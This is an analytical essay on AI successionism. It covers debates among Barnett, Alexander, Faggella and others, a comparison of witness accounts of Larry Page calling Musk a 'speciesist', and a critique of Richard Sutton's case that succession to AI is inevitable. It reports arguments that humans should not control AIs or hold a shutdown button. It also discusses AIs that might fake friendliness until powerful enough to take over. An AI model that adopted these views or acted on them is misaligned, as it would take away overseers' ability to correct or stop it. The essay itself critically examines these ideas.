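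Barnett also doubts that ordinary people care much about the species. He asks us to compare two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 extra years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone alive has two hellish years and a painful death, and then new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the two futures differ both in how well the present generation lives and in who replaces it. The choice shows that people prefer a century of happiness to two years of agony. To find out whether they care about the species, we would have to make the present generation's lives equally good in both futures.

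One of Barnett's critics accepted the charge of speciesism, saying that he values human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed us. He added that calling doubters speciesist doesn't prove the strong claim that the two would be equally valuable. Barnett replied that the AI civilisation might just as easily be better, so we should suspend judgement. That is a reasonable view about value, but it doesn't justify replacing humans, because people who are unsure whether an irreversible change is good have good reason not to make it.

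Another critic argued that we have better grounds for trusting future humans, who will share our genes and much of our culture, than for trusting AIs. Barnett answered that the AIs won't be random minds, since developers will train them on human data. He may be right, but that training is also one of the main reasons to expect AI to be kind. Someone who no longer believes it will make an AI care about us needs to explain why it would still give the AI other values worth having.

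Barnett allows that someone could make an impartial case for delay, but says few have. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* offers one. Gavin, a character from the comments on Panickssery's essay, cares about all minds equally, wherever they are and whatever they are made of. The argument uses the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Our lineage has kept improving from the primordial soup to modern civilisation. AI has a much shorter record, and people have driven most of its improvement. AIs that destroyed us early would therefore be more likely than we are to stagnate or die out, so even Gavin should want humans to continue.

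This argument is weak by itself, because its conclusion depends on what we count as having lasted. If AIs trained on human culture are a continuation of our civilisation, they inherit its long record. The argument does show that someone can oppose replacement without any attachment to humans.

The comment that introduced Gavin also proposed a compromise. Mundane Mandy, who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest. If Gavin's share extends to 10 billion light years, another commenter's rough figure for how far we could reach, Mandy keeps about one part in a thousand of the volume, so Gavin would lose very little by agreeing. One reader objected that Mandy has no reason to risk what she already has for his utopia, which is a fair point if the AI that makes his part possible might also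 kill her.

### The argument over what counts as better

A 2026 series of essays on the forum LessWrong revived these disputes by treating successionism as an ideology. It separates two views that people often conflate. The first is that AIs should steer the future. The second is that a universe in which only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Someone could hold either view without the other, for example by wanting AIs to have most of the experiences while humans keep a veto.

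The dispute over control has become the more heated one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent superintelligence to rule humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even these hopeful visions leave people little room to determine their own lives. In early December 2026, Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputed a statement by the head of the AI company Anthropic that neither he nor the company supports handing control to AI. Someone's willingness to hand over control doesn't show that they accept extinction, since the laboratory employee accepted AI rule because he feared extinction more.

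The essays ask what successionists mean when they call a successor better. In one parable, a salesman offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the real thing. Whatever a forest lover says they value, the salesman promises more of it. The parable is meant to show that we can't list everything we care about, so a successor that scored higher on any list might still lack most of what we value.

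One reader answered that an improved forest wouldn't be plastic. It could have trees the size of redwoods, more kinds of animals and no biting insects, and most people would love it. That is true, so the parable doesn't rule out improvement. But people would visit the better forest and could complain if something was missing, whereas after a complete replacement no humans would be left to notice a mistake.

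The essays are more persuasive against scientific-sounding measures of value, such as complexity. A standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that would produce a thing, and it is highest for random noise. Entropy is highest when everything has dispersed into gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a motionless universe at absolute zero. No successionist wants any of these, so complexity can't be all they care about.

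The series recommends a kind of territoriality, in which people may defend their place in the world without proving they deserve it. A commenter objected that AI companies could say the same about their products, and AIs about the whole universe, in which case the strongest would win. Panickssery's limit, that defending your own place doesn't entitle you to take anyone else's, answers part of this objection. Under that limit, AIs can't use territoriality to justify a takeover, though the limit won't stop AIs that don't respect it.

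### Tests for a successor

Conditional successionists avoid some of these problems by saying what a successor would have to be like. Alexander isn't committed to replacement, but he describes a future he could accept. Robots and cyborgs leave to settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, and have political squabbles and monuments of their own. Humans remain on Earth or die out without anyone killing them. Several things make this future acceptable to him:

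- **Consciousness.** If it disappeared from the universe, he thinks that might be a total loss. It may accompany any sufficiently intelligent processing of information, or only a few kinds.
- **Individuality.** He would be more comfortable with many distinct AIs than with one. Millions of copies of a model might turn out to be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** An AI might need some of these for almost any goal, but others could vanish if its developers optimised it ruthlessly for one purpose.
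- **No replacement by force.**

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts this will happen by default, comparing it to implanting guns in people's arms, which surgeons could do but nobody wants. Judging by chess, a merger probably wouldn't stay competitive either. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

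In his essays and talks, Faggella emphasises that a worthy successor must be conscious and autopoietic. He uses "autopoietic" to mean that it keeps developing new powers and new kinds of experience. He calls the whole range of powers that living things use to persist "potentia", a term he takes from Spinoza. Humans have a small part of it, and he thinks most of what is valuable remains undiscovered. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) questioned him about both traits and about whether it matters if AI is sentient.

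It is hard to say what would fail the second test. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once believed in AI succession and now rejects it, can only guess that potentia means something like "the spark of life". According to the LessWrong essays, Faggella avoids the problems with complexity and entropy only by inventing a word that nobody has defined. A commenter who defends him reads potentia as an open-ended process that respects individuals, not as a quantity to maximise. That reading is more attractive, but no one can use a process as a test without being able to describe how it could go wrong.

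Other lists of what a successor needs are shorter. In *Martin Rees*, his notes to a podcast interview with the cosmologist, Faggella gives Rees's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But consciousness can't be enough, since Alexander's aliens are presumably conscious and we would still be right to fight them. A conscious AI could also be cruel or miserable.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, ask that successors be at least sentient or rational, so a reasoning machine that feels nothing would qualify. Their purpose differs from Faggella's. They think humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, and they want successors ready in case something like an incurable virus is already wiping us out. A low standard makes sense if the alternative is that nothing of us survives, but much less sense for someone choosing to replace healthy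 people.

Yet Lavazza and Vilaça also consider a superintelligence that destroys us. They suggest that it would be a kind of "super-successor", because humans made and educated it and it would contain much of what we had been. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and still had some good descendants. If an AI that destroys us can count as a successor merely because we trained it, the conditions for being a successor don't exclude much.

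*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the most practical list of requirements for a successor. In its proposal, AIs would take over most important decisions, but humans wouldn't have to die out. One version would let current human values govern nearby space while AIs used the distant parts to produce as much value as possible. The list calls for strong evidence, before the handover, that the AIs aren't secretly scheming. They should also be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences, and intelligent enough for the decisions they're given, and they should have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

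### Could anyone check?

A condition protects us only if someone can check whether an AI meets it before the AI is too powerful for us to refuse. Some conditions are much easier to check than others.

| Condition | Possible evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Theories of consciousness applied to the AI's design; what it says about its experiences | The theories disagree; an AI trained on human writing will talk like a conscious being anyway |
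| Individuality | How separate the copies' memories and goals are | Copies could merge, or coordinate completely, later on |
| Art and curiosity | What the AI makes and studies when it has free time | It may be imitating people, and could stop once there are none |
| No use of force | Good behaviour when it has a chance to misbehave | An AI that wants power has a reason to behave well until it has enough |
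| Continued development | New abilities and ideas | Nobody can inspect in advance what it will later become |

The last row is a particular problem for Faggella, and to a lesser extent for Bentham's Bulldog. Both want an AI that can outgrow its present values, because locking in today's opinions might be a terrible mistake. But the more freely an AI can change, the less we can learn about its future character by testing its present one. It would help to test whether the AI changes its mind in response to good arguments and resists bad ones, but testers would still be relying on it to keep doing so in situations that no one had been able to test.

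Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. That would measure ability but not motives. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog would accept as evidence that AIs aren't scheming either consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could misbehave, or interpretability research. Such research studies what is happening inside an AI, so it could in principle expose one that was only pretending to be friendly.

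Conditional successionists also need alignment research, the effort to make AIs reliably have the goals their developers intend, because finding out an AI's motives is part of it. Alexander likewise thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making an AI we could trust to decide humanity's fate. Some successionists reject that work. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's description of people who think it wrong to align AIs with human values at all, because the machines could become our moral superiors.

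The disagreement is partly about what alignment is for. A successionist can consistently object to making AIs obey us forever, or to giving them every opinion that people held in 2026. But developers who want a conscious, curious and peaceful successor still need to know how to produce those traits and how to check for them. They also need to control what they are building for long enough to get it right, and to be able to stop if it goes wrong. Anyone who rejects all of this is hoping the AI will happen to meet their conditions.

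People who want AI to be aligned don't necessarily want humans to stay as they are. Torres argues that many people who reject AI successionism want an aligned superintelligence so that they can upload their minds or merge with machines, and become the posthumans who replace our species.

Conditional successionism therefore gives little comfort to someone who adopts it after losing an argument about whether AI will be kind. If developers can't yet make an AI care about people, they probably can't ensure that it will be peaceful or care about art either. Whether it would be conscious is a separate uncertainty.

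## Larry Page's "specieist" remark and the witnesses to it

The best-known accusation of speciesism in an argument about AI is Larry Page's against Elon Musk. Page was running Google at the time, and Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX. Writers often cite the exchange to show that a leading technology executive didn't mind AI replacing humanity. It could also be an example of successionism as a fallback, because in some versions Page predicts a wonderful future and calls Musk a "specieist" only after Musk objects. The four main accounts differ about what Page said, in what order, and in which year.

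### The four accounts

The earliest account comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was there. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley. Over dinner, Tegmark and Page discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk debated into the early hours. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay this future, or that the military would take AI over.

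Musk kept asking for details, including why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that Musk treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article, describe the same party. They interviewed more than 80 people about the origins of the AI race, including two of the party's guests. Theirs is the clearest account of the order of events:

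1. Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. Many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win.
2. Musk said that in that case we were doomed, because the machines would destroy humanity.
3. Page, now frustrated, insisted that people should pursue his utopia.
4. Page called Musk a specieist.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In his account, *The control key* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk begins by warning that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make our species irrelevant or extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since this would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answers that human consciousness is a precious flicker of light that we shouldn't let go out. Page thinks this is sentimental,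 asks why consciousness in a machine would be less valuable, and calls Musk a "specist". Musk replies that yes, he is pro-human. Musk was one of Isaacson's sources. *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) reports that he told Isaacson about the falling-out himself.

Musk gave the fourth account under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015, for abandoning its mission as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and testified that Page had predicted AI would bring utopia. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk said he asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page then called him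 a speciesist.

### 2013 or 2015?

The evidence for 2015 is better because Tegmark gives an exact date and published it only two years later, and the Times reporters spoke to two guests. *AI Valley* (Rivlin, 2025), a book on the AI business, also places a bitter argument between the two men in the summer of 2015, though Rivlin may have relied on the earlier accounts.

Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI only weakly supports Isaacson's date of 2013. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) follows Isaacson's wording so closely that it puts quotation marks around a sentence that was only a paraphrase in Isaacson's account, so it is not a separate source for the date. By the time Musk testified, he had changed the year to 2015.

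Musk and Page may have had more than one argument. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and tried to stop the sale because he didn't want Page to control the future of AI. The two men evidently disagreed by then, and Page could have made the same accusation twice.

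If Page was already calling humanity's replacement the next stage of evolution in 2013, he wasn't falling back on a new position when he defended it in 2015.

Later summaries have added to the confusion and may leave readers with a conversation that no witness described. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls the argument "a 2017 conversation", 2017 being the year Tegmark's book came out. Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a Business Insider article about the 2015 party, with an ellipsis where the article had mentioned Isaacson's date of 2013. As a result, Musk's "pro-human" reply, which comes from Isaacson, appears to have been made at the party. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* explains "specist" as favouring humans over other mammals, which is closer to Singer's concern than to Page's.

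### Did Page change his position?

The table sets each account against the three-part test for a shift.

| Account | Page's prediction before the objection | Musk's objection | Page's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Digital life is desirable, and the outcome will almost certainly be good | Why wouldn't it destroy everything we care about? | Accuses Musk of speciesism "at times" |
| Metz and colleagues | Humans merge with machines, and the best intelligence wins | The machines will destroy humanity | Insists on his utopia, then makes the accusation |
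| Isaacson | None | AI might make us extinct | Asks why it would matter, then makes the accusation |
| Musk's testimony, in Roytburg and Dawn | AI will bring utopia | What if AI wipes out all humans? | That would be fine if AI survived; then makes the accusation |

Musk's testimony comes closest to showing a shift. It would show one if Page predicted a utopia for humans before Musk asked about extinction. But Tegmark's account gives a reason to doubt that Page meant a utopia for humans, because in it the good outcome Page expects is the spread of digital life. He could be very optimistic about that without promising humans anything.

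In the Times account, Page predicts that the best intelligence will win. Musk objects by pointing out that humans may lose, and Page doesn't withdraw the prediction. This exchange can also look like a retreat, because Page begins with a hopeful vision and ends with an insult, but the possibility that humans lose was already part of that vision.

This reading is less certain if Page expected humans to merge with machines, because he may then have thought we would be among the winners in an altered form. He could have accused Musk of caring too much about human biology without himself accepting that anyone had to die. Metz and colleagues write that the two men debated whether AI would "elevate humanity or destroy it", which suggests that Page expected humans to benefit. But this is the reporters' summary of the debate, and they don't attribute the phrase to Page.

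In Isaacson's version there is no shift, because Page never tries to reassure Musk. Musk warns about extinction, but Page answers a slightly different question by asking why it would matter if machines surpassed us. Computers have surpassed us at chess without making anyone extinct, so a person could accept being surpassed and still dread extinction.

I think Page most likely expected a digital future to be good and didn't think its value depended on humans remaining the dominant form of intelligence. In Tegmark's account, he defends both views from the beginning. No account has him claiming that AI would be benevolent toward humans. The closest is Tegmark's report that Page expected a good outcome if we let digital minds be free, so his optimism depended partly on how we treat them.

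Nor is the accusation itself a statement that human survival doesn't matter. Only the testimony has Page say outright that extinction would be fine.

The accounts also leave unclear what kind of successor Page would have accepted. In Isaacson's version, his argument depends on a machine being conscious, which would make him a conditional successionist. In the testimony, AI only has to survive. He told Tegmark at dinner that consciousness was a red herring, which could fit the testimony, but he may have meant only that consciousness had little bearing on what AI would do.

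### How reliable are the witnesses?

There is good evidence that Page made the accusation. Tegmark was at the party and published his account in 2017, before Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and long before he sued the company. Musk also told a version of the story on television in April 2023, ten months before his first lawsuit, so he didn't invent it for the trial.

But Musk had a strong interest in how the jury understood the story. Roytburg reports that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. The story supported his claim that he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit to protect people from companies like Google. He also owned a competitor, xAI, and acknowledged in court that it was a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk was nursing "sour grapes"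 after losing a power struggle.

Musk's story also became more damaging to Page over time. In the 2023 interview quoted by Thier, Musk said that "at least my perception" was that Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough, and he traced OpenAI's existence to their late-night conversations about the subject. In Isaacson's account, Page had asked a question about machines surpassing humans. In the 2024 lawsuit, this became a reply to Musk's warning about extinction, and Page supposedly said extinction would "merely" be the next stage of evolution. By 2026, Musk's account had Page explicitly accepting the death of all humans, and Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of a single insult.

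Musk may have remembered more when lawyers questioned him, or he may have left out the worst part earlier. People also tend to make a story more dramatic when they tell it often. No other witness reports that Page said extinction would be fine, so I give that claim much less weight than the accusation of speciesism.

Tegmark had connections to Musk too. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, and in January 2015 Musk pledged to fund its AI safety research programme. Penguin Random House also uses Musk's endorsement of *Life 3.0* to promote the book. Tegmark nevertheless describes Page warmly and calls his defence of digital life passionate and eloquent, which suggests that these ties did not bias him against Page.

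A more likely problem is that Tegmark tidied up the argument. He was sorting opinions about AI into schools of thought, and he used Page as the leading example of "digital utopianism", his own label for one of them. The idea of a utopia also appears in the Times article and in reports of Musk's testimony, but it may have come from Tegmark's book rather than from Page, in which case it isn't evidence that Page promised humans a wonderful future.

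The Times account has two guests as sources, but the reporters don't name them, and they were recalling a conversation from eight years earlier. Tegmark could have been one of them, so his account and theirs may not be independent. The setting can't have helped anyone's memory either, since Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, was whispering outdoors late at night while some of the more than 30 people at the party gathered closer to hear.

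Everything the trial added to the story came from Musk: a sworn version, a direct question about extinction and a corrected date. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026. The verdict doesn't show whether he was truthful about Page, because the case concerned OpenAI's conduct.

Page does not appear to have publicly confirmed, denied or explained the remark. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Larry Page?* (2026), he has also neither confirmed nor denied Musk's related claim that Page wanted to build a "digital god". Page has largely stayed out of public debates about AI safety, so his silence is poor evidence that Musk's account is right.

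One of Page's public statements from the period is slight evidence that he cared whether humans survived. At a TED event in 2014, he said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". He was praising a friend's company, though, and he could have valued a backup of humanity while valuing digital life more. Page could clear up much of the uncertainty by explaining what he expected to happen to people who didn't merge with machines.

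## Richard Sutton's argument for succession, 2023 to 2026

Richard Sutton has explained his view of AI replacing humanity in lectures and interviews. This makes it easier to establish what he said and when than it is with Page, whose view is known mostly through other people's memories of a party. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He and Andrew Barto published a textbook on the subject in 1998, according to *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from Amii, the Alberta institute he advises. He won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing.

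Sutton doesn't expect today's chatbots to succeed us. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he considers large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. He wants to build agents that start with almost no human knowledge and keep learning from their own experience. It is harder to be confident about the values of such agents. Matthew Barnett expected AIs to resemble us partly because developers will train them on human data, and Sutton's agents would rely on it much less.

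### The four steps

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview published in September 2025, asked him about succession directly. Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation controls the whole world, and people don't agree about how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
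4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans augmented by AI, but his argument doesn't establish which to expect. The second possibility could be much easier to accept, since augmented humans might still remember their grandparents and think of themselves as human.

Patel agreed with all four steps, but some are weaker than others. The first is true today, but governments could restrict AI without agreeing about how to run the world. Countries that agreed about little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though an agreement on AI would be much harder to reach and enforce because AI is far more valuable than refrigerants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, rejects the idea that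 humans will always be unable to coordinate. Sutton may be right, but the lack of a world government isn't enough to show it.

Sutton also argues against the kind of coordination that he thinks won't happen. *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports a May 2025 talk in Edmonton in which he criticised calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power. He said fear was driving these calls and compared them to speech restrictions and tariffs. If nobody could stop AI anyway, there would be less need to talk people out of trying. Sutton could answer that failed attempts at control also do damage, and he does worry that central authorities will abuse their power. But if his campaign succeeds, it will help make the first step of his argument true. Opposing every pause also conflicts with Hendrycks's point that even an admirer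 of AI successors should want time to get them right.

Succession doesn't require the second step, because developers could build a superintelligence without understanding it. Sutton needs that step for his more hopeful claim that AI will be the first intelligence we understand, since we will have designed it. The Tech reports that he can imagine a core design of about five pages of code. But by his account, that code would contain nothing about the world, and the agent would work out its knowledge and many of its smaller goals itself. Someone could understand every line without knowing what a particular agent had learned or was about to do.

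The third step is the easiest to accept. AlphaZero, one of Sutton's favourite examples, learned chess by playing and became far better than any human. There is no obvious reason for other abilities to stop at our level. Most of the disagreement is about timing. Sutton said in June 2025 that superintelligent agents would take several decades.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, that power inevitably goes to the most intelligent. Humans have great power over less intelligent animals, but the cleverest humans seldom run countries. Sutton heard a related objection from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at the University of Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to believe, given that humans hunted the moa and the great auk to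 extinction. Sutton nevertheless agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. He has not explained how to avoid it if the fourth step is true. Even if it is true, the step shows only that AIs would end up in charge, and humans might live on under them for a very long time.

### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

None of the four steps implies that succession would be good. We all expect to die, but few of us conclude that we should look forward to it. Sutton told Patel that some possible outcomes are bad, but he still encourages people to think positively, for reasons separate from the four steps.

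People have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, so Sutton thinks success would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asks us to take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AIs could design other AIs, and so change faster and in more ways than living things can. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this stage.

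Bernard Williams would have replied that the universe has no point of view, and that even if it had one, a new stage in its history needn't be an improvement. Sutton's third, more personal reason is that we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He finds it odd, though, that people could choose such a strong feeling.

Patel didn't think kinship was enough. He said the Nazis were human too, and we would be very worried about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. He added that people who like the present are more suspicious of change. He thinks the present is "pretty bad", so he is open to change.

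Patel argued that a person can dislike the present and still care what replaces it. He gave the example of a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar but should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting a revolution. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to have things go our way because we were here first. He thought people should concentrate on their own families and goals, which they have much more control over. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one person wants, because others will want something different and the result will be conflict.

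This modesty is hard to reconcile with his work. Sutton co-founded the Openmind Research Institute in 2023 to do basic AI research, and has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. If this work leads to superintelligence, it will change the lives of billions of people who had no say in it, which is a much larger intervention in the future than Patel was proposing.

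### Giving AI good values

Patel suggested treating AI as sensible parents treat their children. Such parents try to give their children values that would make them behave decently if they ever had power, without planning for their son to become president or their daughter to run Intel. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it, but said that people can teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first settling what true morality is.

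Sutton partly accepted this. He agreed that parents try to teach general principles that make a good future more likely, and said that we should also want change to be voluntary rather than imposed. But he expected children to keep developing values that their parents and grandparents find strange.

Sutton's condition that change be voluntary is demanding, if he means it. Most people presumably wouldn't volunteer to have AIs take over, and certainly not to have AIs kill them. Sutton didn't say what should happen if they refuse. If succession is inevitable, their refusal would make no difference. Mowshowitz credits him with wanting us to choose deliberately among possible futures and steer toward the good ones. That reading is generous, because each time Patel proposed some steering in the interview, Sutton emphasised how little control we have or should expect.

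Elsewhere Sutton trusts an AI's surroundings more than its values. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that in a lecture in Singapore that June, he blamed the dangers of AI on people and said we should change the world AIs live in rather than the AIs themselves. He said that people who grow up where cooperation isn't rational don't cooperate, and that he wanted AIs to find cooperation natural.

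This could work while AIs need something from us. An AI that cooperates because cooperating is rational has less reason to continue once it can take what it wants, and Sutton predicts in the fourth step of his argument that it eventually will be able to. It would then need another reason to care about us, such as the values Patel wanted to teach it.

### "Anything sacred about human DNA"

In October 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay about "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people untroubled by the possibility that AI will push humanity aside. Its writer had noticed Sutton through a post on X asking why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they became smarter. A long extract on Slashdot includes their conversation.

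Sutton told the writer that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children. He asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He said that in much of the discussion about AI, people just assume we want to be able to control it.

The writer then asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe humans out if they stopped liking having them around. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He said humans are the most interesting part of the universe at the moment, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humans really were keeping the universe from becoming as good as it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

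Sutton's answer applies only if humans are holding the universe back, a condition that the writer's question didn't include. AIs could dislike us and kill us even if we weren't holding it back, so Sutton didn't say that he would accept extermination by any AI whatever. This makes him a conditional successionist, but his condition is vague. He didn't explain what the best universe would contain or who would decide that we were in its way. If the AIs decide, the condition doesn't protect us. It also seems to permit an involuntary change.

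The remark about DNA is true but irrelevant, because people who object to AIs killing everyone are seldom worried about DNA itself. Scott Alexander's argument against the alien fleet relied on a right to life, which would be just as strong if humans were made of something else.

A parent wanting that button does seem monstrous, as the comparison with children suggests, but much of the horror comes from the child's death, whereas software can be restarted. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, an interview from about 2017, Sutton observed that a digitised person with a backup wouldn't have to die. Switching off an AI with a backup might be closer to sedating it, which could still wrong a conscious being but is much easier to justify in an emergency.

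Families also manage without a button because no child grows up able to overpower everyone else. If an adult son set out to kill his relatives, they could stop him, by force if necessary, and still love him. The comparison gives us a reason not to mistreat AIs that turn out to be persons, but no reason to let them kill us.

### Did Sutton begin by expecting AI to be kind?

Whether Sutton's successionism is a fallback depends on what he said first. His statements, in order, are these:

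- **About 2017.** In the University of Alberta interview, he says AI is less about making an alternative to humanity than about understanding it, and calls it "the natural continuation of what humans are". He attributes fear of AI to a long history of being scared of newcomers, who end up taking the jobs we didn't want.
- **2023, Shanghai.** He says that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, the statement that Truthdig later quoted.
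- **2023, Toronto.** Rifat reports that he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. He wanted people to consider treating some AIs as citizens, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He expected humans and AIs to live together peacefully even with different goals, and suggested that AIs we held down might eventually assert themselves as our "successors".
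- **August 2024.** He appears on Daniel Faggella's podcast series about worthy successors, in an episode that The Trajectory's *Richard Sutton* (2024) subtitles "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".
- **June 2025, Singapore.** He calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and, according to NUS News, believes the outcome will be an "unalloyed good" for the world.
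- **August 2025, Alberta.** He opens a keynote at a reinforcement learning conference by saying that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world, as the blogger galtay summarises it.
- **11 September 2025, Shanghai.** Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he accused people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI of stoking it. He also presented the four steps.
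- **September and October 2025.** Patel's interview and the *Journal* essay come out.

Sutton's undated abstract for a UCLA talk, *The future of AI*, belongs with his later statements. In it, he tells people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", almost exactly the words he used in Shanghai in September 2025, and warns against centralised control "based on fear/safety".

Sutton's earlier statements count heavily against reading those from June to October 2025 as a retreat from calling succession an unalloyed good to saying that extinction would be OK. He was telling people not to resist succession in 2023, two years before the *Journal* asked him about extermination. He had also presented the four steps in Shanghai about two weeks before the interview with Patel came out, so he did not think them up under pressure from Patel.

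His optimistic statements are also less reassuring than they seem. "Good for the world" doesn't necessarily mean good for humans, especially from someone who recommends the point of view of the universe. He came nearest to the benevolence claim in Toronto, where he expected peaceful coexistence. But he based this on how people with different goals already get along, not on AI's intelligence. People get along partly because none of them is strong enough to subdue all the rest, so the comparison is least helpful for the superintelligent AIs he has in mind.

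His theory of intelligence gives him no reason to make the benevolence claim either. He told Patel that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and that the reward an agent pursues is arbitrary, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. A chess program's reward is winning, and a squirrel's might be getting nuts.

Sutton therefore fails the first part of the test for a shift, because he never said that intelligence would make AI kind to humans. He did make a milder kind of retreat in the *Journal* conversation, where he didn't say that human extinction could be acceptable until the writer asked. He may not have said it so plainly before. But he had just been defending the claim that we shouldn't want to control AIs, so the question challenged his view of control.

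Sutton's position may have shifted earlier. In 2017 he sounded reassuring about what AI would mean for people, and by 2023 he was talking about successors. He may have changed his mind in those years, or he may always have thought that a natural continuation of humanity could do without humans. There is no record from that period of anyone challenging him in a way that would connect the two statements.

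In 2026 Sutton sounded reassuring again. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, a host asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said. He thought the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans, and that large language models were the ones at risk. He had mentioned earlier that he and the hosts had talked about investing that day, so he had a good reason not to alarm them. His answer is also compatible with everything he said in 2025, because the world could be more exciting for humans for a few centuries before anything succeeded them. The hosts said they agreed with him and didn't ask about the longer term.

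## What effective accelerationists have written about human survival

Like Sutton, Guillaume Verdon, who started effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos, argues from the history of the universe, but he relies on thermodynamics. He and a pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022, two months after he announced the movement. Few people had heard of e/acc then, so the essay is good evidence of what they thought before critics challenged them.

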